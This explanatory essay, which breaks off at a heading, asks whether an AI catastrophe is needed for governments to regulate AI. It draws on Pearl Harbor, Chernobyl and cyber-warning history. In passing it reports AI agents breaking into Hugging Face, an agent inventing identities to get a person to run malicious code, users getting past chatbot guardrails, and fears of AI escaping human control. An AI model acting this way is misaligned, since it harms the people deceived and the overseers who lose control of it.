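# AI "Pearl Harbor" warnings: does it take a disaster to get AI governed, and would one help?

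## What is an AI "Pearl Harbor", and who says one is needed?

An AI "Pearl Harbor" is a hypothetical disaster in which artificial intelligence does damage so large and visible that governments start to control the technology seriously. The phrase comes up in debates about AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies build and use AI). Many researchers, and several heads of leading AI companies, think future systems could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. Some who hold this view have given up on persuading governments by argument and expect strict rules only after a catastrophe. According to a second-hand report, the head of one AI company considers a limited catastrophe the best outcome still possible.

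Mario Herger, a technology trend researcher in Silicon Valley, used the phrase in a 2021 blog post. The phrase refers to Japan's 1941 attack on an American naval base, which killed about 2,400 people and drew the United States into the Second World War. Herger wrote that AI safety would get priority only after an attack in which an AI caused thousands of deaths or robbed a government of hundreds of billions of euros. Cuthbertson (2025) described the post in *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, published in The Independent, a British newspaper. Herger thought that people could prepare for an AI disaster and defend themselves against it, but that "we do not take it seriously until it happens". He imagined a glitch that makes humanoid robots attack people en masse, or a malicious AI that seizes critical infrastructure and causes deadly blackouts. He also told Cuthbertson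 that he was a "techno optimist" and that AI was on the whole getting safer.

Herger was adapting "cyber Pearl Harbor", a term security specialists had long used. Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, observed that the term had no clear meaning but still mattered in public debate. Much the same is true of the AI version.

The better-known form of the claim refers to Chernobyl rather than Pearl Harbor and comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In October 2025, he said on John Sherman's podcast For Humanity (2025) that the head of a major AI company had told him his best hope for a good future was a "Chernobyl-scale" AI disaster. Russell repeated the story at a summit in India in February 2026, adding that the executive thought such a disaster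 "would get governments to regulate", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Russell gave the fullest version in the summer of 2026, on another podcast with the historian Nils Gilman, and Gardels quotes it at length in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. In that version, the executive did not expect governments to step in before a disaster on that scale. If they never stepped in, he expected a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later, so he saw the smaller disaster as the good outcome by comparison.

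Russell has not named this person, and everything known about the remark comes from Russell. His three accounts are consistent over some nine months, but that is evidence of little more than a steady memory. Nobody outside the conversation can tell whether the chief was stating a considered position or just feeling gloomy. Others have also overstated or misattributed the remark. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* presents one man's opinion as a conclusion reached by "the industry's own leadership". NDTV's opening lines attribute the opinion to Russell himself, and Gardels ends by hoping that Russell is wrong about it.

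Russell himself wants rules in place before an accident. In September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he asked for safety conditions that a company must meet before it may release a system, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines already must. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him calling governments' present hands-off policy "a total dereliction of duty" and explaining that he had travelled to the Indian summit because it helps if governments understand the issue. This suggests he thinks governments can be persuaded to act without a disaster.

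### Four terms

Writers on this subject use several terms for events that change minds, often loosely. The example of a dangerous road junction shows how the terms differ.

A warning shot is an event that makes a much larger future danger believable to the public or to governments while there is still time to act. For example, a lorry whose brakes fail on a hill might flatten a garden wall and convince the neighbours that a lorry could one day hit the school behind it.

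In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. For example, a bus crash at a junction kills six people, and the mayor hears of it on the same evening news as everyone else.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a car running a red light and passing a metre behind a cyclist.

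A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, making major change possible. For example, in the month after a bus crash at a junction, everyone agrees that the junction is dangerous, the town's engineers have had a roundabout design ready for years, and the council faces an election.

One event can fit several of these descriptions or only one. On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet radar station outside Moscow when five intercontinental missiles appeared on his screen. According to Cuthbertson, protocol required him to alert his superiors, which might have set off a nuclear strike on the United States. Petrov distrusted the computer and held back. The new early-warning system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. This was a very near miss, and the AI Incident Database,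 a public index of dangerous moments involving computer systems started in 2018, lists it as incident number one. But it was not a warning shot in 1983, because the Soviet authorities kept it secret and the public and other governments could not learn from it.

The hopeful version of the disaster argument works only if something terrible happens, people see it as a sign of something worse, and a proposal is ready before their alarm fades.

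### The comparisons in use

Researchers have also compared a possible AI disaster to events other than Pearl Harbor and Chernobyl. In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, used the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that he called a Hindenburg moment for AI "very plausible" because companies under unbearable commercial pressure were selling a promising technology before they had tested it properly. As evidence, he cited how easily users get past chatbots' guardrails. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, warned that a Chernobyl-style catastrophe is only a matter of time, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. Russell has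 also mentioned COVID-19, but only to indicate scale.

| Event | What happened | Who has applied it to AI | Response it brings to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Japanese aircraft attacked a US naval base and killed about 2,400 people | Mario Herger in 2021, quoted by Cuthbertson | War against an enemy |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A reactor exploded at a nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine | An unnamed company chief, as Russell told For Humanity in October 2025; Geoffrey Hinton in November 2026, reported by Landymore | Regulation |
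| Hindenburg, 1937 | A passenger airship caught fire while landing in New Jersey | Michael Wooldridge in February 2026, in The Guardian | Abandoning the technology |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | A pandemic killed some 20 million people, by Russell's figure | Stuart Russell in mid-2026, reported by Gilman | None; Russell used it to show how large a disaster could be |

The last column matters more than speakers seem to notice, because choosing an analogy also means choosing a remedy. The United States answered Pearl Harbor by going to war, which is an odd model for someone who wants companies to test their products. Passenger airships never recovered from the Hindenburg disaster, so Wooldridge's comparison should worry anyone who hopes AI will cure diseases, though it might appeal to someone who wants AI development to end. Chernobyl is the only event in the table that those who cite it associate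 with a technology continuing under stricter rules, which may be why the unnamed chief chose it.

The comparisons also differ in who is at fault. Pearl Harbor was a planned attack, while Chernobyl was an accident that NDTV's report describes as a cautionary tale about secrecy and ignored safety protocols. People who warn of an AI disaster sometimes mean an attack and sometimes an accident, even within one article. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, described to Cuthbertson a paralysing attack on every networked computer in the world at once, but conceded that it would probably take a form of AI that did not exist yet. He also described harm building up through neglect, as people trust many systems too early. Cuthbertson adds that if an AI had been doing Petrov's job in 1983, the disaster might already have happened, without anyone's malice. Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws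 avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) applies the phrase "Chernobyl moment" to the use of AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Governments will go after whoever caused the harm, and a foreign attacker calls for very different laws than a careless company does.

Russell has been more exact than most about the size of the disaster. Gilman reports his figures: Chernobyl killed around four thousand people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money, while COVID-19 killed twenty million and cost sixteen trillion. The Chernobyl figures are close to what Herger had in mind in 2021, which was thousands dead or hundreds of billions lost. COVID-19 killed five thousand times as many people as Chernobyl and cost sixteen times as much. Most of Chernobyl's four thousand deaths are projected cancer deaths over later decades; the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about thirty people. So "Chernobyl-scale"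 could mean a few dozen deaths within months, or thousands that are visible only in statistics. Asked what an AI version would look like, Russell described hackers' tools knocking out a whole country's electricity supply, or shutting down its banks and payments for weeks. The dead would mostly be people who depend on hospitals or on deliveries of medicine. He also named an engineered pathogen, which for now an AI could not produce without human help.

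### Likely, necessary, useful

These comparisons conflate three claims that a person can believe separately: that a disaster is likely, that governments will not act without one, and that a disaster would do good.

Hinton and Wooldridge, as reported, make the claim about likelihood. They are forecasting what the technology and the companies that sell it will do, not how parliaments will respond. Even so, speakers who make this claim may have different disasters in mind. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate mankind, and Hinton saw "a significant chance of that". Extermination is the event that an AI Chernobyl is supposed to prevent. When a headline about a Chernobyl appears above an answer about extermination, readers can easily think the experts predict a single catastrophe.

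Herger claims that a disaster is politically necessary for AI to be governed. Taken literally, this is false, because governments have legislated on AI without waiting for mass deaths. Bove counts China and the European Union among the powers with a harder stance on regulation, and the United States and India among those that have left companies mostly free. The narrower claim worth arguing about is that, without a disaster, no government will impose controls strict enough to hold back the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) in the countries where those companies work.

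Even this version is hard to test, as an episode from mid-2026 shows. Russell told Gilman that the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend a new model three days after its release because it had shown alarming skill at cyberattacks in tests. Nobody had died. Russell added that the White House had begun talking to the companies about an approval system like the one for medicines, which he thought would have been unthinkable six months earlier. Within a couple of weeks the government lifted its restrictions, and the model went back on sale. Someone who believes a disaster is necessary could argue that fear without any deaths led to only two weeks of restrictions, while a sceptic could reply that the government stopped a frontier product because of test results, which the theory rules out. Gilman writes that he and Russell did not settle whether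 the episode was progress or only more proof that governments act when they are frightened.

The unnamed chief goes furthest, by claiming that a disaster would be useful. That doesn't follow from the claim that one is necessary. Governments might act only after a disaster and then act badly, by banning something harmless or taking over the dangerous work for their armies. Someone could also think a disaster useful but unnecessary, because laws would come anyway and a shock would bring them sooner. McGregor takes the danger seriously but accepts neither claim. He hopes that his database will do for AI what acid rain and oil spills did for the environment, and steer society "without a need for learning from a Pearl Harbor moment". The comparison is a little strained, since oil spills are themselves disasters, but a record of many small harms differs from one enormous harm, and people can build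 such a record on purpose.

### The argument in steps

None of the people quoted so far has set the reasoning out in full. Assembled from what Herger wrote and what Russell reports, it goes like this:

1. The danger from advanced AI is abstract. It lies mostly in the future and experts disagree about it.
2. Governments react to harm they can see, and put off costly measures against harm they can only imagine.
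3. A smaller disaster will come before an irreversible one.
4. Officials and the public will blame AI for that smaller disaster.
5. What governments then do will reduce the larger risk.

It would follow that the most realistic route to controlling frontier AI runs through a disaster.

Russell told NDTV that people cannot picture losing control to a superior intelligence any more than chimpanzees can picture how humans might wipe them out, because a chimpanzee has no idea of a nuclear weapon. The danger has become a little less abstract since Herger wrote. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gardels took the break-in as the moment a theoretical worry became fact.

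Herger asserts, with an "as always", that governments wait for visible harm, but does not argue the point. The companies' predicament gives the assertion some support. Russell describes their chief executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. A chief executive who held back a product until it was safe would lose his investors and his job, and a rival would sell the product instead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said publicly that they would stop if everyone else did. Russell reads such statements as signals to governments to broker or impose an agreement. If governments also wait, each party is waiting for another, and someone inside the deadlock might understandably look for an outside shock to break it.

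The argument depends more than it seems to on a small disaster coming before a large one. That order is plausible if AI systems grow more capable gradually, because weaker systems would then do their damage before stronger ones exist. Russell told Gilman that the transition to a loss of control would not be sharp. But he described an earlier and less visible threshold, the point at which the time left before humans lose control becomes shorter than the time researchers need to learn how to keep it. Most of the people he talks to think the world has already passed that point. If they are right, a disaster that only spurred research would come too late. To help, it would have to make governments halt or slow the building of more capable systems. The chief wanted "regulation", which could mean anything from a labelling rule to a ban.

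People will readily blame AI for a disaster if its role is obvious, but how obvious it is depends on the scenario. Storms and old transformers can also cause a power grid failure like the one in Russell's scenario, whereas McGregor's attack on all the world's computers at once would have fewer possible causes.

One reader of Gilman's essay doubted that the response would help. The reader asked why anyone would expect governments to be fit to come to the rescue when things go wrong, given that they are neglecting and defunding the expertise that regulation depends on. The chief's plan, if it is a plan, assumes that the state is already capable and lacks only a motive.

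The five steps do not all support the same conclusion. The abstractness of the danger and the habits of governments imply at most that strict rules will not come without a disaster. Calling a disaster the best case also requires assuming that it will arrive in time, that people will interpret it correctly and that the response will work. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each, given that the previous ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

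The chief's ranking also depends on comparing only two outcomes, a limited disaster followed by regulation and no regulation followed by ruin. He leaves out the possibility that governments regulate without a disaster, which he evidently thinks is out of reach. He also leaves out the possibility that a disaster kills thousands and little changes, and Russell reports nothing about his view of that.

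### Is it wrong to hope for one?

Many people are repelled by the chief's remark before they have examined it. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development share the reaction, although they stand to gain from any surge of public fear. They say it is callous to wish for a disaster because it would make one's work easier, and that doing so leads people who set out to prevent catastrophes to look for the bright side of one. Gilman instead criticizes an industry "hoping for a survivable catastrophe because it seems more achievable than proactive governance".

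Decent people can be tempted to hope for a smaller disaster because it could reduce the number of expected deaths. Suppose a Chernobyl kills four thousand people, which is Russell's figure, and the larger catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. If only expected deaths count, the smaller disaster is worth having when it lowers the probability of the larger one by more than four thousand in eight billion, or one in two million. For a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, the threshold is one in four hundred. Both thresholds will seem very low to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 or 20 per cent, as Russell says some company chiefs do.

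By the same calculation, if the smaller disaster raised the probability of extinction by one part in two million, for instance by setting off a military race, it would double the expected loss instead of offsetting it. No one can estimate the effect of a future disaster on world politics to within one part in two million, or even one in four hundred. The calculation therefore gives no reason to hope for a disaster unless one already knows that the response would be good, which is the point in dispute. An older objection is that the four thousand victims would not have agreed to the exchange.

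The chief may not have been hoping for a disaster. In the version Gardels quotes, he compares two bad futures and says which he would prefer, much as a doctor might say, without wishing the patient harm, that a mild heart attack at fifty may be the best thing for someone who will not stop smoking. But unlike the doctor, the chief runs one of the companies that might cause the harm, and he can make it less likely in ways that campaigners and professors cannot. Russell's account of the race explains why the chief does not stop alone, but not why he said this privately to an academic when Amodei and Hassabis have publicly called for a joint halt and kept their jobs.

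Others reply that people can prepare for a policy window without wishing for harm, just as hospitals rehearse for train crashes without wanting them. Draft laws, trained inspectors and good relations with officials would all be useful in a disaster, and most would be useful even without one. Windows can also open without victims. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a burst of policymaking, though much of it had little effect. People who accept this reply tend to hope for a policy window without specifying what would cause it.

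This kind of preparation creates a moral hazard. An organisation with proposals ready for a catastrophe has some reason to treat mishaps as catastrophes, and less reason to spend money on preventing real ones. The hospital avoids this problem because it gains nothing from a crash, whereas a campaign gains attention, members and donations from a catastrophe. The campaign's leaders would have to guard against the temptation deliberately, most simply by putting the same effort into getting the rules passed now.

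## Is Pearl Harbor a good comparison for AI?

Herger used Pearl Harbor to mean a disaster that ends indifference. Historians have been at least as interested in the months before the attack, when American officials had a good deal of evidence and still left the fleet exposed. So an "AI Pearl Harbor" can mean a failure to read warnings or the sudden political will that follows a disaster. Pearl Harbor is a better guide to that failure than to the kind of political will that people worried about AI hope for.

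### Why the warnings failed

In 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington could predict most of Tokyo's diplomatic moves. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) argues that the attack still surprised them because the relevant evidence, though plentiful, was scattered across several agencies and mixed with far more that was irrelevant or pointed somewhere else. She called the useful evidence signals and the rest noise. Three of her examples show how sensible people missed the signals.

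On 24 September 1941 Tokyo told its consul in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The US Army had translated the message by 9 October. In hindsight it looks like a request for a target map, but Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in other ports, including Manila, Panama and Seattle. Naval officers in Washington put the extra detail down to Japanese thoroughness or a wish to keep messages short, and nobody passed the message to the commander of the fleet.

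At the start of December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs for the second time in a month, and American listeners lost track of its aircraft carriers. When this had happened before, the carriers had probably been in home waters, using low-power signals that did not reach Hawaii. Analysts assumed the same was true again, but the carriers were crossing the north Pacific in radio silence.

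On the morning of the attack, two soldiers at a radar station on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching, about fifty minutes before the first bombs fell. They telephoned the information centre. The lieutenant on duty knew that American bombers were due from California at about that time and from roughly that direction, and told the men not to worry.

Each of these explanations was reasonable at the time. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as Japan's target. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. It became clear which evidence mattered only after the attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote the book's foreword, added that people fail to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too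 late. In the same passage, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he also mentions dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of.

Northridge's article *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, which the CIA has since declassified, puts more weight on prejudice. Foreign observers in China had watched Japanese troops and pilots perform well, but many Americans still believed that the Japanese could only copy Western weapons and had eyesight too poor for flying. Northridge recalls a university professor who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and that the attack would almost certainly include a naval raid on Hawaii. The professor had no access to secrets and relied on newspapers and on having seen the Japanese army in action. That same weekend, well-known officials, journalists and businessmen at a conference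 in the Midwest agreed that the United States was unlikely to fight in the Pacific.

One professor's correct prediction is weak evidence, since with enough forecasters somebody is usually right. Still, Northridge's explanation fits Wohlstetter's well enough, because people decide what counts as noise partly by what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI systems only recombine text will dismiss an odd result as a software bug, while someone who expects catastrophe may see every bug as an early sign of it.

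Could a better method have helped? *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of an analyst who must decide each day whether to raise the alarm or wait for more information. The analyst starts with a probability for each stage the enemy's plans might have reached, updates these probabilities as signals arrive, and projects them forward to estimate when an attack might come. She then weighs the harm of a false alert against the harm of missing a real attack, counting an alert that comes too late for the planned response as a miss.

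The core of that comparison fits on one line. Suppose an alert costs *c*, an attack without warning costs *L*, and a timely alert would prevent the whole loss. Then the analyst should raise the alarm once the probability of attack, *p*, satisfies

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

If a surprise attack would do two hundred times as much harm as an alert, an alert is justified once the probability of an attack reaches 0.5 per cent. This is why Blum and Paté-Cornell think such reasoning might have been valuable in 1941, even though each possible attack was fairly unlikely. They also find that the carriers' silence was very informative, though they had the benefit of hindsight and knew which silence to study. An analyst who sounds the alarm at exactly 0.5 per cent will also be wrong 199 times out of 200, and that many false alarms soon become a problem themselves.

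Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that a response can come quickly. A base commander can scatter parked aircraft within hours, but the European Union took more than three years to bring its proposed AI law into force. If the response takes years, the warning has to come while the evidence is still weak. The second assumption is that the analyst and the person she warns want the same thing. With AI, the company that built the system is often the first to see a worrying test result, and it may lose money if the government acts.

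In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a remedy for scattered signals. She describes two recent incidents as the kind of warning that people understand only after a catastrophe. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions. In the other incident, an AI agent from Anthropic invented identities to try to get a person to run malicious code. Easterly wants a council of AI companies and intelligence officials to meet weekly and identify the most dangerous plausible interpretation of such events. The council would send each assessment to one senior White House official with authority to order tests or an emergency response.

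The council would address Wohlstetter's complaint that different agencies held different pieces, but it would not remove the noise. Easterly's list of ignored warnings includes the September 11 attacks, the Challenger shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. In each case, the feared event happened. A list of false alarms would be longer and much harder to compile, and every week the council would have to tell real warnings from false ones before knowing the outcome.

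The situation in 1941 also differed from today's because American officials already believed that Japan was dangerous. On 27 November, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a message explicitly labelled a war warning, and they still did not expect an attack on Hawaii. Many officials today doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Even if an event persuaded them that it could, they still would not know where the next one would come from.

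### What the attack changed

Pearl Harbor changed opinion in Congress as sharply and quickly as any advocate of AI regulation could want. In August 1941, the House of Representatives extended the military draft by a single vote, 203 to 202. On 8 December, the day after the attack, Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war on Japan, and the House agreed by 388 to 1.

The new unity went into fighting a war. Factories, conscription and military spending expanded faster than would have been politically possible in November, though the draft and large arms programmes already existed. In February 1942 the government halted the production of civilian cars, an encouraging precedent for ordering a rich industry to stop in a democracy. But it did so because it wanted the factories for tanks and aircraft, and a government that took control of AI data centres in an emergency might want them for weapons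 too.

The same alarm led the government to harm people who had done nothing wrong. Also in February 1942, Roosevelt signed an order that let the army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and held them in inland camps. In Hawaii, where the attack had happened, more than a third of the population had Japanese ancestry. The authorities there interned fewer than 2% of these residents, partly because the islands could not have functioned without them. Hawaii instead spent almost three years under martial law. The Supreme Court upheld the mainland removals in 1944, and Congress did not apologise until 1988.

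It took much longer to find out what had gone wrong than to go to war. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*, an early inquiry ordered by Roosevelt blamed the commanders in Hawaii, and army and navy reports released in August 1945 put much of the blame on Washington. Congress had postponed its investigation until the war was over. Its joint committee then heard 44 witnesses and published some 14,000 pages of exhibits. Members fought over access to documents, once splitting exactly along party lines, and the weary public never took much interest. Eight of the ten members signed a majority report that found "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty", and two Republican senators dissented. Some Americans suspected that Roosevelt had let the attack happen to get the country into the war, but the majority report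 rejected the charge. The cryptologist William Friedman, in a paper the NSA has released, guessed that people had written fifteen million words about who was responsible.

Useful reform did come out of this. The committee recommended bringing intelligence work together and giving the agencies clearer responsibilities. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (August 1946), by the CIA's short-lived predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, examined the committee's report for lessons a month after it came out. The National Security Act of 1947, passed five and a half years after the attack, addressed Wohlstetter's problem by reorganising the military and the intelligence services. It established the CIA and put the armed services under a secretary of defence. The Senate's historians trace parts of the act to the committee's findings, though experience of the war and rivalry with the Soviet Union pushed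 in the same direction.

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for taking a matter out of ordinary politics by treating it as a threat to national survival, which justifies emergency measures and secrecy. In their 1998 book *Security*, which set out the theory, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that a danger, however serious, is securitised only when someone with authority says that survival is at stake and an audience accepts it. Once the audience agrees, as it did within a day of Pearl Harbor, leaders can do things that voters, courts or legislators would normally prevent.

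Some who fear AI would welcome that, because they think survival is at stake and ordinary politics is too slow. But the secrecy comes with the speed. In August 1945 President Truman ordered officials to keep the codebreaking programme from the public, and he let some of them share what they knew only after the joint committee objected. Outside scientists and journalists would struggle to check an AI safety programme run with that much secrecy. Easterly's council would have a milder version of this problem, since it would produce classified assessments.

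### Three decades of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

The phrase "AI Pearl Harbor" is too new to have much of a record, but similar warnings about computer security date back to 1991. That year Winn Schwartau, a writer on the subject, told a congressional committee that the country's poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen. The best-known version came in October 2012, when Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains, poison water supplies and shut down the power grid. In 2001, a commission on space policy chaired by Donald Rumsfeld had also warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor" against American satellites.

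In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), communication scholars Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton of the University of Utah traced the phrase through 25 years of debate. Its meaning stayed much the same: a catastrophic attack with physical effects that was always said to be imminent. Government officials did the most to spread the phrase, and news media repeated their claims without much questioning. Officials were often vague about who would carry out the attack and often gave no evidence.

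Then in 2016 Russia interfered in the US presidential election by stealing and leaking emails and by running fake accounts on social media. This caused no physical damage such as derailed trains. In *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), an article for a defence news site, Lawson and Middleton worry that fear of one sort of attack could weaken the response to the attacks that do occur. Schelling's foreword similarly argued that a "poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few familiar dangers, helped cause the surprise of 1941. People who invoke Pearl Harbor to prevent another surprise can develop the same fixation.

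Kallberg (2021), in *Staring Down the Digital Fulda Gap*, suggests why the picture lasted. The Fulda Gap was a stretch of lowland in West Germany where NATO expected a Soviet tank assault that never came. Kallberg, a researcher at the US military academy at West Point, thinks cyber specialists have fixated in the same way on an attack on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Homeland security officials need a large domestic threat to justify their role, military officers struggle to picture a cyber war, and the public understands a blackout. A scenario that suits so many people's needs meets few critics inside government, even if no one is acting in bad faith.

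Others stretch the phrase to cover events that do not fit it. An essay reposted by Strategic Study India (2015) uses "piggybacking" to mean exploiting natural disasters and other unrelated emergencies to promote fear of cyberattacks. Commentators also applied the Pearl Harbor label to two large hacks, one of US government personnel records and one that spread through SolarWinds software. An article on the Cato Institute's website objects that neither hack caused anything like the death and destruction the phrase implies, and that everyone would know without being told if a real cyber Pearl Harbor had occurred.

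Defenders of the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" have a decent case that the warnings improved cyber defence. Kallberg (2021), in *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor*, wants to retire the phrase but grants that the fear was probably reasonable in the 1990s, when companies were connecting systems to the internet with hardly any protection. The phrase may have helped people at the time see how far the damage could spread. Over the following two decades, most companies, utilities and local governments invested heavily in security, trained staff and arranged backups. If the warnings persuaded them to do this, the disaster may have been absent because the warnings worked, and its absence doesn't show that they were wrong. Defenders can also point to incidents that make the scenario look realistic. Hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and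 in 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years.

This defence assumes that the slogan persuaded companies to spend. They also had ordinary reasons to, since criminals were robbing them every day, and nobody can say how much of the money was due to the slogan. The slogan did poorly when it was used to push for specific legislation. Panetta spoke while a bill to set security standards for critical infrastructure was stuck in the Senate, and a month later the Senate blocked it again. The government did impose its first mandatory cybersecurity rules on pipelines in 2021, within weeks of a ransomware attack that shut the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast for several days. The criminals wanted money and killed nobody, but their attack achieved what three decades of warnings about a far larger one had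 not, at least for pipelines.

The critics study what officials and journalists said, which cannot show whether listeners grew fatigued and stopped paying attention. There is stronger evidence that the slogan misdirected its users, who were watching for the wrong attack. Cyber defence did improve while the slogan was in use, for several reasons.

### Likenesses and differences

A comparison can also keep shaping institutions long after people stop noticing that it is a comparison. In LawAI's *AI is Like…*, AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 comparisons for AI and describes how such comparisons affect what gets on the agenda and which remedies seem natural. In one of his examples, the US military treated "cyberspace" for more than a decade as another domain of war beside land, sea, air and space. That helped to expand the military's role in computer security and supported the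 creation of US Cyber Command, its headquarters for operations on computer networks. If officials call AI systems products, they will turn to product safety law, which deals poorly with risks that arise during development.

Maas thinks words have limited influence. He cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment more than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the "virus" readers also preferred policing and punishment. The choice of metaphor shifted opinion slightly, and comparing AI to Pearl Harbor may not do much more.

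In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard political scientist Richard Neustadt and historian Ernest May proposed a simple method for such cases. Before deciding what to do, officials should write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, then list how the present case resembles the past one and how it differs. Without such a method, Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued about Vietnam in 1965 partly by arguing over which earlier crisis it resembled. An essay for the Rockefeller Foundation applies that episode to the search for metaphors for AI.

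Here is such a list for Pearl Harbor.

| | Pearl Harbor | A possible AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or accident | A planned attack by another state | Either, or an accident that begins with someone's misuse |
| Duration | About two hours on one morning | A blackout might take minutes; harm from misplaced trust could build up over years |
| Culprit | Known at once | Possibly disputed; OpenAI needed several days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face |
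| Recovery | The navy returned all but three of the 21 sunk or damaged ships to service | Possible after a limited disaster, perhaps not after a loss of control |
| Warnings | Mostly secret, and split between agencies | Many are public, while companies hold the most detailed evidence |
| Who can prevent a repeat | Mainly the armed forces | Mainly the companies that build the systems, and whoever regulates them |

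The comparison holds mostly for the time before the event. In both cases, the people who should act receive ambiguous evidence, have reasons to discount it, and cannot check it against an outcome that has not happened yet. If a foreign government or terrorist group used AI to shut down hospitals, the aftermath would also resemble Pearl Harbor's, because there would be an enemy and the victims would want to strike back.

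Most of the other scenarios are accidents, and for those the comparison is misleading. Americans in 1941 knew that a foreign enemy had attacked them. After an AI accident, the companies and the officials who had failed to regulate them would be suspects, which would give both a motive to look for foreign involvement. Even with a known enemy, Americans argued for years about who had been negligent and whether the president had wanted the attack. An AI company could face stronger suspicion if its chief had privately called a limited disaster the best available outcome.

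The lesson people draw from Pearl Harbor also depends on which side they identify with. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites without warning. His brother Robert and others objected that the United States would then be acting as Japan had in 1941. They used the comparison to argue for restraint, and Tierney (2007), in *Pearl Harbor In Reverse*, treats it as a moral analogy. People who invoke Pearl Harbor about AI nearly always cast their own country as the victim, so the comparison rarely leads them to ask what their own side might be about to do.

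The table omits the difference that may matter most to the argument about disasters. A warning shot has to come early enough to be useful, but Pearl Harbor was already the start of the larger disaster. By the time the attack had convinced everyone of the danger, it was too late to prevent the war that followed, in which some 400,000 American service members died, roughly 170 for every person killed on 7 December.

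## How does a disaster turn into a law?

Congress declared war the day after Pearl Harbor but took more than five years to reorganise the intelligence services that had missed the attack. Declaring war takes little more than a vote, but a regulatory law also needs a drafted text, people who will fight for it against those who stand to lose money, and legislators who still care when the vote comes. Between 1972 and 1998 an economist, a psychologist and two political scientists each explained part of this process. The American drug law that followed a mass poisoning in 1937 is a good test of how much their explanations cover.

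In the autumn of 1937, people in the American South began to die after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a sweet liquid medicine for infections. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee had wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug, in liquid form. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by the law professor David Cavers, reports that the company dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison, and checked the result only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Animal tests or a search of the published literature would have revealed the danger. Cavers put the deaths at 73 or more, perhaps over 90. Later counts are higher. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 71 adults and 34 children, and History News Network's *Don't limit the powers of the FDA* gives 107 in all.

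The company had broken almost no law. Under a 1906 act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take action against mislabelled or adulterated products, but nobody had to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. The FDA's only legal ground for seizing Massengill's elixir was that its label was false, because an elixir is properly a solution in alcohol and this product contained none.

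### Why these deaths alarmed people

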